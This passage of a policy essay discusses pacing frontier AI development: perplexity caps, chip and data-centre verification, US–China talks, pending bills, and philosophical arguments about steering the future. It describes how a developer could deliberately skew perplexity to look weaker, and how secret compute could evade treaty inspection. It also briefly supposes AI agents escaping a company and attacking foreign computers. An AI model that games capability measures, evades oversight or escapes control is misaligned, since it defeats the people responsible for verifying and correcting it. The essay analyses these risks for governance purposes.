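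Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but companies measure it on different data, and it does not reflect improvements they make after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could manipulate it, for example because a very capable model could avoid the letter "Z" and would then predict badly whenever that letter appeared.

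Suppose a model normally gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, but its developer makes it give almost no chance, 10⁻²⁰, to one word in every hundred. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to each correct word. It rises from 8 to:

e^(0.99 × ln 8 + 0.01 × ln 10²⁰) ≈ 12.4

The model would look much weaker than it was. Larsen and his co-authors still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a larger system.

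### How to check limits on training

Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that a large project is hard to hide completely. Verification proposals therefore focus on hardware.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Who has large amounts of computing power | Misses smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began |
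| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Cannot distinguish training from ordinary use |
| Inspecting data centres and their records | Whether a declared project stayed within a limit | May expose military or commercial secrets |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's records of it are accurate | Cannot find a run that the developer never declared |
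| Monitoring devices attached to chips | How the chips are being used over time | Owners may tamper with the devices |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and new research methods | Staff may be loyal or afraid to speak |

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days. A secret data centre with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years, so inspectors could miss many small sites without missing a dangerous run.

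That advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. If the computation needed to build an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years those 1,000 chips could train a model as capable as one trained at the original limit in less than 11 months. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or also restrict research into better algorithms. Such research is much harder to monitor because a few people may be able to test an idea on a small number of chips.

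Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 2% of its registered chips for a banned project, inspectors who examined accurate records from 100 randomly chosen chips would miss it about 13% of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time for 300 chips. But random checks cannot detect chips missing from the register. At a US Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang on whether he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to a company called Megaspeed, amid allegations that its chips had reached China.

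*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers use each new model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days have passed. To help an auditor check this, the developer would send a "hash" of the model, a short string of characters computed from its weights. The auditor would never see the weights, but any change to them would produce a different hash. The hash would prove that the developer had the model on a certain date. The auditor would still need other evidence, such as computer logs, to show that nobody was secretly using a newer model.

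These methods are most reliable when several are used together, because someone who evades the chip register still has to hide the data centre's electricity use and keep its staff quiet. But the methods would provide much less protection once a developer had trained a dangerous model, since a copy could run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

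At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The White House said the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI".

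An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. This helps with the private information problem that Fearon describes, although each government would still have to believe the other's explanation. The channel does little about the commitment problem, because neither government has promised to slow AI development.

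The governments also left important details unsettled. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

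The next exchange under the dialogue was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The leaders met on November 19, but it is unclear whether officials held the exchange.

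After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This appears to go further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent also spoke of "major" military operations, which could leave out many smaller ones. Human involvement could mean anything from planning an attack to approving a computer's recommendation in a few seconds, and each country would find it very hard to check what happened inside the other's command system.

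Competition continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the United States needed to keep its lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

### Calls at the United Nations

World leaders discussed pacing AI development at the UN General Assembly in the week of the Washington summit, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists several of that week's events. The UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must remain under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate and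 adopt common standards for testing models.

Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His opposition matters more than the number of countries in favour, because many of the leading developers are American. A group of 22 countries could still make access to its markets depend on safety rules, as Montreal Protocol members did with trade. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements. However, the declaration imposes no penalties.

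### What is binding

By early December, existing government powers over the sale and release of models were the strongest restraint on American AI companies. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Fortune reports that the administration imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency. Such restrictions keep a model from customers, but the company can still use it internally to help build the next one.

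*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has not passed a law requiring this. Companies that hire their own auditors may also face the conflict of interest that worries Karpf.

As of December 4, 2026, none of the three major proposals in Congress had become law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

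Anthropic's own measures depend on its willingness to keep them. It can end the 14-day experiment or resume training early, and the main consequence for the company would be damage to its reputation. The dialogue with China and the declaration at the UN similarly depend on governments continuing to want them.

### Whether rivals would follow

Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". He writes that when new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a safety policy, the companies they turned down become more interested in that policy. Altman's promise to adopt embedded evaluators is some evidence for this. But evaluators slow a company very little, and rivals may be less willing to copy a long delay.

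The same difficulty arises between countries. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is 9 months, and American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue as before. China catches up after 18 months, during which the Americans make 9 months' worth of progress, so they gain 9 extra months. If they slowed to 75% of their earlier speed, China would need 36 months to catch up, but the Americans would still gain only 9 months.

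If China's pace does not change, the United States can delay by no more than the length of its lead without falling behind. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, which would equal or exceed the American lead. He would use export controls to preserve that lead. A slowdown in the United States might also slow Chinese developers, to the extent that they learn from American models.

Lifland doubts this would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and therefore an international agreement. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume research, going as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful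 AI first.

Amodei's plan for coordination with China starts with easier agreements. Both countries could first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. They could then agree to test models before release, and eventually to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. He compares this last step to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles without removing either side's ability to deter an attack. Inspectors could count many of those missiles by satellite. They couldn't measure the speed of AI self-improvement that way, so a limit on it would depend heavily on untested methods for checking chips and data centres.

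### How developers could use the extra time

A slowdown could also fail if people wasted the extra time. Amodei thinks they would have wasted it in 2023, when many researchers called for a six-month pause. Models then were too weak to act on their own or deceive people in sophisticated ways, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine directly.

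He argues that a year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI systems. Nobody has shown how much risk a month of safety research removes, so it is hard to say how long a slowdown should last, even before considering the harm to people from delay.

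A pause in training can make AI development less safe if companies continue to improve their algorithms. When training resumes, the next model may be much more capable than the last, and developers will have had no chance to study the stages in between. Annawang's proposal avoids this by letting training continue while holding each new model for safety tests.

Pachocki suggested tying a limit to a concrete milestone. Unlike a fixed date, this would give companies a reason to use the time well, because they could not move on until they had made progress on safety. The companies would need to agree on the milestone before they knew who would reach it first, and an independent body would have to decide when a company had reached it.

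## The case against steering the future on purpose

Anyone who wants to hold AI back until researchers reach a milestone has to trust somebody to choose the right milestone and somebody to enforce the wait. Some critics of deliberate steering think nobody knows enough to make such choices. Others fear the power that enforcement would require, or point to the people who would die during the wait.

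### What planners cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the classic argument that the facts an economic planner would need never exist in one place. A shipper knows which cargo vessels are sailing half-empty this week, and an estate agent knows which houses have just come up for sale. Much of this knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences in location or quality may matter.

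Markets let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and buyers use less of it or switch to substitutes. The makers of those substitutes then adjust too, and hardly any of these people need to know that a mine has closed.

Hayek was arguing against "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan", and limiting one activity requires much less knowledge. Suppose two factories each release 10 tonnes of a pollutant, and a regulator wants to halve the total. One factory can cut its pollution for $2 a tonne and the other for $8, but the regulator knows neither figure. Ordering each to cut 5 tonnes would cost them $50. If the regulator instead gives each factory permits for 5 tonnes and lets them trade, the first factory will sell its permits to the second and stop polluting, for a total cost of $20. The regulator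 has to know how much pollution is acceptable, but not how best to reduce it. The Montreal Protocol similarly let each country choose which CFCs to cut first.

Hayek also accepted that experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. Whether a chemical destroys ozone is a scientific question, and so, in part, is whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

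Hayek's argument still has some force against limits on AI. A cap on computing power treats two models alike if they took the same amount of computation to train, even if one predicts protein shapes and the other breaks into computers. A cap that made sense in 2026 could also be useless a few years later, as conditions change. Both problems favour limits that regulators can revise quickly. Hayek also disliked letting organized industries plan for themselves, which he equated with monopoly. AI companies that set a common pace among themselves would come fairly close to that.

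Over the very long run, ignorance is a problem for markets as well as for planners. Prices reflect what people alive today will pay, so the first farmers could not have learned from them that farming would harm their descendants' health. Hayek's argument is a good reason to distrust detailed designs for the distant future, but little reason to expect the future to turn out well without them.

### Whether markets and taxes would be enough

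A government could accept Hayek's point and still tax harmful activities, break up monopolies and redistribute income, while leaving everything else to people's choices. Most rich democracies already try to do this, so this approach would require fewer new institutions than most plans for steering AI.

Economists often support this approach with two theorems. Under the first, trade in competitive markets leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, in which nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. It assumes that no buyer or seller can influence prices, that people know what they are buying, that markets exist for everything they care about, and that their dealings do not affect outsiders. Under the second, a society can reach any Pareto efficient outcome through markets if it first redistributes wealth in the right way. The second theorem requires further assumptions, which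 large economies of scale can violate.

Neither theorem shows that markets maximize welfare. If one person owned everything and would be worse off giving any of it away, that allocation would be Pareto efficient even if everyone else starved.

This matters more if AI replaces most labour, because people without savings or land would have little to sell. Redistribution could fix this, but people would then rely on a government that no longer relies on them, a danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. The theorems also treat people and their preferences as fixed. In Assadi's example of digital minds, competition changes both, so an economy could satisfy all its participants even though almost nobody alive today would have wanted them to replace us.

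Taxes on harm, which the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, work well for many ordinary problems. If a factory earns $30 from an activity that costs its neighbours $50, a tax of $50 will make it stop. If it earns $70, it will pay the tax and carry on, and the gain will exceed the harm.

Extreme risks are harder to tax. Suppose that releasing an AI model carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, the right tax is $8 trillion. No company could pay that, so the tax would amount to a ban. The government would also have to charge it in advance, since nobody could collect it after the disaster. And someone would have to estimate the probability of disaster, which requires much the same judgement as setting a safety limit.

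A frontier model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy, which favours a few large suppliers. Using antitrust law to break them up would reduce their power but could add competitors to the race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors usually meant more danger.

The market approach is weakest between states. No authority can tax a country for making its neighbours less safe, and states that compete for relative power cannot all gain from trading it. Taxes and antitrust law may be enough for harms that a single government can measure and that companies can afford to pay for. Other harms would require some kind of agreement between countries.

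### Whether a world state would become a permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that agreements to prevent disasters could lead to something worse. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he asks why the totalitarian governments of the 20th century did not last longer. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from within.

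Caplan thinks the Soviet and Chinese regimes reformed because Stalin and Mao had died and later leaders were less willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth, not because their systems had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The later leaders could also see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would then learn less from other countries and fall behind them.

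A totalitarian world state would not face this choice. Its officials would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. New technology could also help it control who came to power. Caplan suggests that brain scans or genetic tests might keep sceptics out of the ruling party, and that life extension might keep the same dictator in office indefinitely. Assadi mentions life extension too, but as a way for humanity to hold on to the values it has chosen.

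Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. If such a government would be as bad as human extinction, and uniting the world would raise its probability from 0.1% to 25%, then uniting the world would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have often exaggerated problems that seemed to demand drastic action.

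He admits that his numbers involve guesswork, and the evidence behind them is thin. The collapses of the Soviet bloc's governments were so closely connected that he counts them as roughly one case. No world government has ever existed, so nobody knows how often one would become totalitarian.

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. In *On the emergence of history's reins*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D suggest that people might be happier to give their leaders far more power if AI made governments much better at learning what people want and at answering to them. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people who regretted choosing a world government could not "vote with their feet", because there would be nowhere else to go.

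Caplan thought it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to dominate the others, because it could not keep the technology to itself for long enough. Supporters of the dominance doctrine now believe a country could dominate the others this way. If they are right, a world of independent countries offers less protection than Caplan supposed, because the winner of an AI race might impose a world government by force.

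### Whether a world government would decay

Hanson worries about nearly the opposite problem, that a world government might decay with nothing to replace it. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them, that older firms grow more slowly, and that empires rise and fall. Competitive industries and whole ecosystems last longer because new firms and species replace those that decline. He leaves open whether a world government would decay, and asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent it.

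Hanson's argument gives some reason to doubt that Caplan's tyranny would be permanent, since a decaying government might eventually fall. But its fall could also destroy the only civilization. Hanson also thinks weak government helped past cultures adapt, because it left more room for competition. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that more capable institutions could let places function with much less competition, and those with bad goals would then go wrong faster.

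Hanson therefore worries most about a world government that works well but pursues the wrong goal. His example in *Beware Competent World Govt* is a government that tries to survive for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

### The argument for stronger control

Bostrom has made the best-known argument on the other side. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, or removed all the glass and metal from the world. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, today's population would include about 8,000 people willing and able to do it.

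The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world gets much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at coordinating states. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

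In the worst case, Bostrom writes, prevention might involve everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would step in when it found some. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that it would also create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could use it for oppression. But a country that waited until someone had published a dangerous discovery might have only days to respond, which is too little time to build such a system.

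Hanson replies, in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody has shown him data showing that small groups become more destructive over time. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and did not find a strong one. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases, because people can imagine equally extreme cases in which stronger government is the danger.

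The missing trend is only modest evidence against Bostrom, because in his story a graph of bomb damage drawn in 1932 would have shown no sign of the danger. But the lack of warning also makes his hypothesis very hard to test, and the case for watching everyone depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes reducing the danger without mass surveillance. Researchers would map which technologies lead to which others, so that governments could find the dangerous ones before anyone built them. Ćirković also wants governments to resist totalitarianism, arguing that brutal regimes produce people who want to destroy the world. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence. If he is right, though, intrusive surveillance might create some of the attackers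 it was meant to catch. The map could also show attackers which technologies to pursue.

### Control without a single ruler

Bostrom recommends that anyone acting on his argument consider starting with partial measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that other laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Monitoring large data centres would also intrude on far fewer people than freedom tags would, but that advantage would disappear if dangerous AI could eventually run on home computers.

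States can also share control of a monitoring system. Bostrom suggests designing one that works only when several independent parties give permission and that shows each official only the information needed for a decision. He is not sure how well this would work in practice.

Caplan warns that even a narrow international body can grow. A world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its aims would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and the European Economic Community did become the European Union. The Montreal Protocol, however, has bound countries for nearly 40 years, backed by trade restrictions, and its institutions still deal only with a limited set of chemicals. This does not prove that an AI agency would stay within its limits, since AI affects much more of the economy than those chemicals do.

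### Power over later generations

Even a democratic and carefully limited authority could rule over people who had no say in creating it. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis warns of a ruling class of "Conditioners". His warning starts from the claim that humanity's power over nature is always a power some people have over others. Contraception, for example, lets one generation decide whether members of the next will exist.

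In the past, this power had limits because each generation changed what it inherited and rebelled against its parents. The Conditioners would remove that limit with eugenics and scientific conditioning. Later people might have better machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, who would have decided in advance how those machines were to be used.

Lewis added that the people in charge would have only their own impulses to guide them once they regarded all moral values as something to manufacture in others. In his view, those impulses came from nature, so the conquest of nature would end with nature in control. His point about power does not depend on this part of the argument, which is less convincing because people can criticize some of their values by appealing to others without giving up morality altogether.

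One reply is that people shape later generations whether they mean to or not. The first farmers had no plan for humanity, but their descendants had to live with the results of farming. Avoiding steering therefore does not leave later generations free, though a generation could deliberately try to leave its successors able to change course.

This is the purpose of MacAskill's proposal to keep many futures possible, and of Forethought's suggestion that major commitments be explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, and that frequent expiry would make government unstable. Frequent expiry would also cause trouble for an AI treaty, because a country could secretly prepare for the day the limits ended.

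Keeping future options open requires ruling some out. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its basic principles of democracy and human dignity, so its founders restricted later voters to protect their ability to choose. Most people would probably accept that restriction, but the founders still had to decide what it should cover.

Lewis's objection is strongest when steering changes what people want. Putting an expiry date on an arrangement does little to protect people if its founders have also raised everyone to be content with it. Anyone who takes his objection seriously has reason to be much more cautious about engineering minds, human or digital, than about passing laws.

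### The cost of delay

Keeping options open often takes time, and many people will die while they wait. Bostrom has written on both sides of this problem.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at once, so every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of roughly 10¹⁴ potential lives. He still concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total welfare should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

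That calculation gives people who do not yet exist the same weight as people who do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching it increases their life expectancy when:

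(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

These figures compare launching immediately with never launching. If people can wait while researchers make AI safer, the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk, and each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch. Ignoring the years people live while they wait, the best delay in whole years is as follows.

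| Yearly fall in the remaining AI risk | Best delay | Chance of surviving to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 80% |
| 20% | 3 years | 83% |
| 90% | 1 year | 96% |

The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if it improves very slowly and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. Bostrom's more detailed models show the same pattern, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers could learn most during that pause because they would have the real system to study.

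The two papers differ on how much delay a safer launch justifies. With a 2.5% yearly chance of death, people who care only about those alive now should wait up to about five months to reduce the risk by one percentage point. In "Astronomical Waste", the same reduction justifies a delay of more than 10 million years.

Häggström calls the 2026 paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Because the simple formula counts only average life expectancy, it would also justify killing 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that, which suggests they care about more than the average.

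Even if only a tenth of the survivors got the new treatments and lived for 1,400 years, while the rest lived for 40, the acceptable risk would still be about 77%. Leaving out future generations matters far more than assuming that everyone would get the treatments. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would need to consider important factors the paper does not cover.

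People also differ in how long they can wait. Those who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch of superintelligence. But Bostrom points out that if people expected treatments that greatly slowed ageing to arrive without it, many could wait decades for safer AI and still live to benefit.

A well-timed pause needs at least as much coordination as a long one, because developers would have to stop just when their systems had become most valuable. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't support leaving the timing to competition. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For example, an exemption for national security could push AI research into the military, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

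### Whether an unchosen future would be bad

Efforts to steer the future also lose much of their appeal if competition would produce a good future without them. This is separate from Assadi's puzzle about whether such efforts could succeed. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a future that hardly anyone would choose. Engineers learn to copy human brains into computers, creating "ems" that think and feel much as the original people did. Because companies can copy good workers freely, wages fall to about the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of a few hundred highly productive people, and they spend most of their time working.

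Hanson does not regard this as a dystopia. Ems need not suffer hunger or disease, could live in pleasant virtual surroundings, and would be copied from people who were good at their jobs and willing to do them. Most humans in history have also lived near subsistence, and many presumably found their lives worth living. Hanson suspects that people today would recoil from the em world much as foragers might have recoiled from ours.

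How good such a future would be depends partly on whether total or average welfare matters more. Suppose competition leads to 2 trillion ems whose lives are worth 1 each, while a carefully chosen future would have 10 billion people whose lives are worth 100 each. The em world has twice the total welfare, 2 trillion against 1 trillion, but only a hundredth of the average. If the chance that ems are conscious is only 40%, the em world's expected total falls to 0.8 trillion, and the chosen future is better by both measures.

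Alexander, who reviewed the book in 2016, doubted that competition would stop at creatures so much like us. Employers would gain from removing whatever distracted an em from its work, and an economy might eventually keep growing with nobody in it who could enjoy the results. Hanson answers by assuming that brains will be so complicated that, at first, people could copy them but change them only slightly, so ems would keep their friendships, jokes and ambitions. That protection would last only until someone learned to redesign brains. Hanson limits his detailed forecast to the first year or two of the em era, measured by ordinary clocks, and leaves open what would come next.
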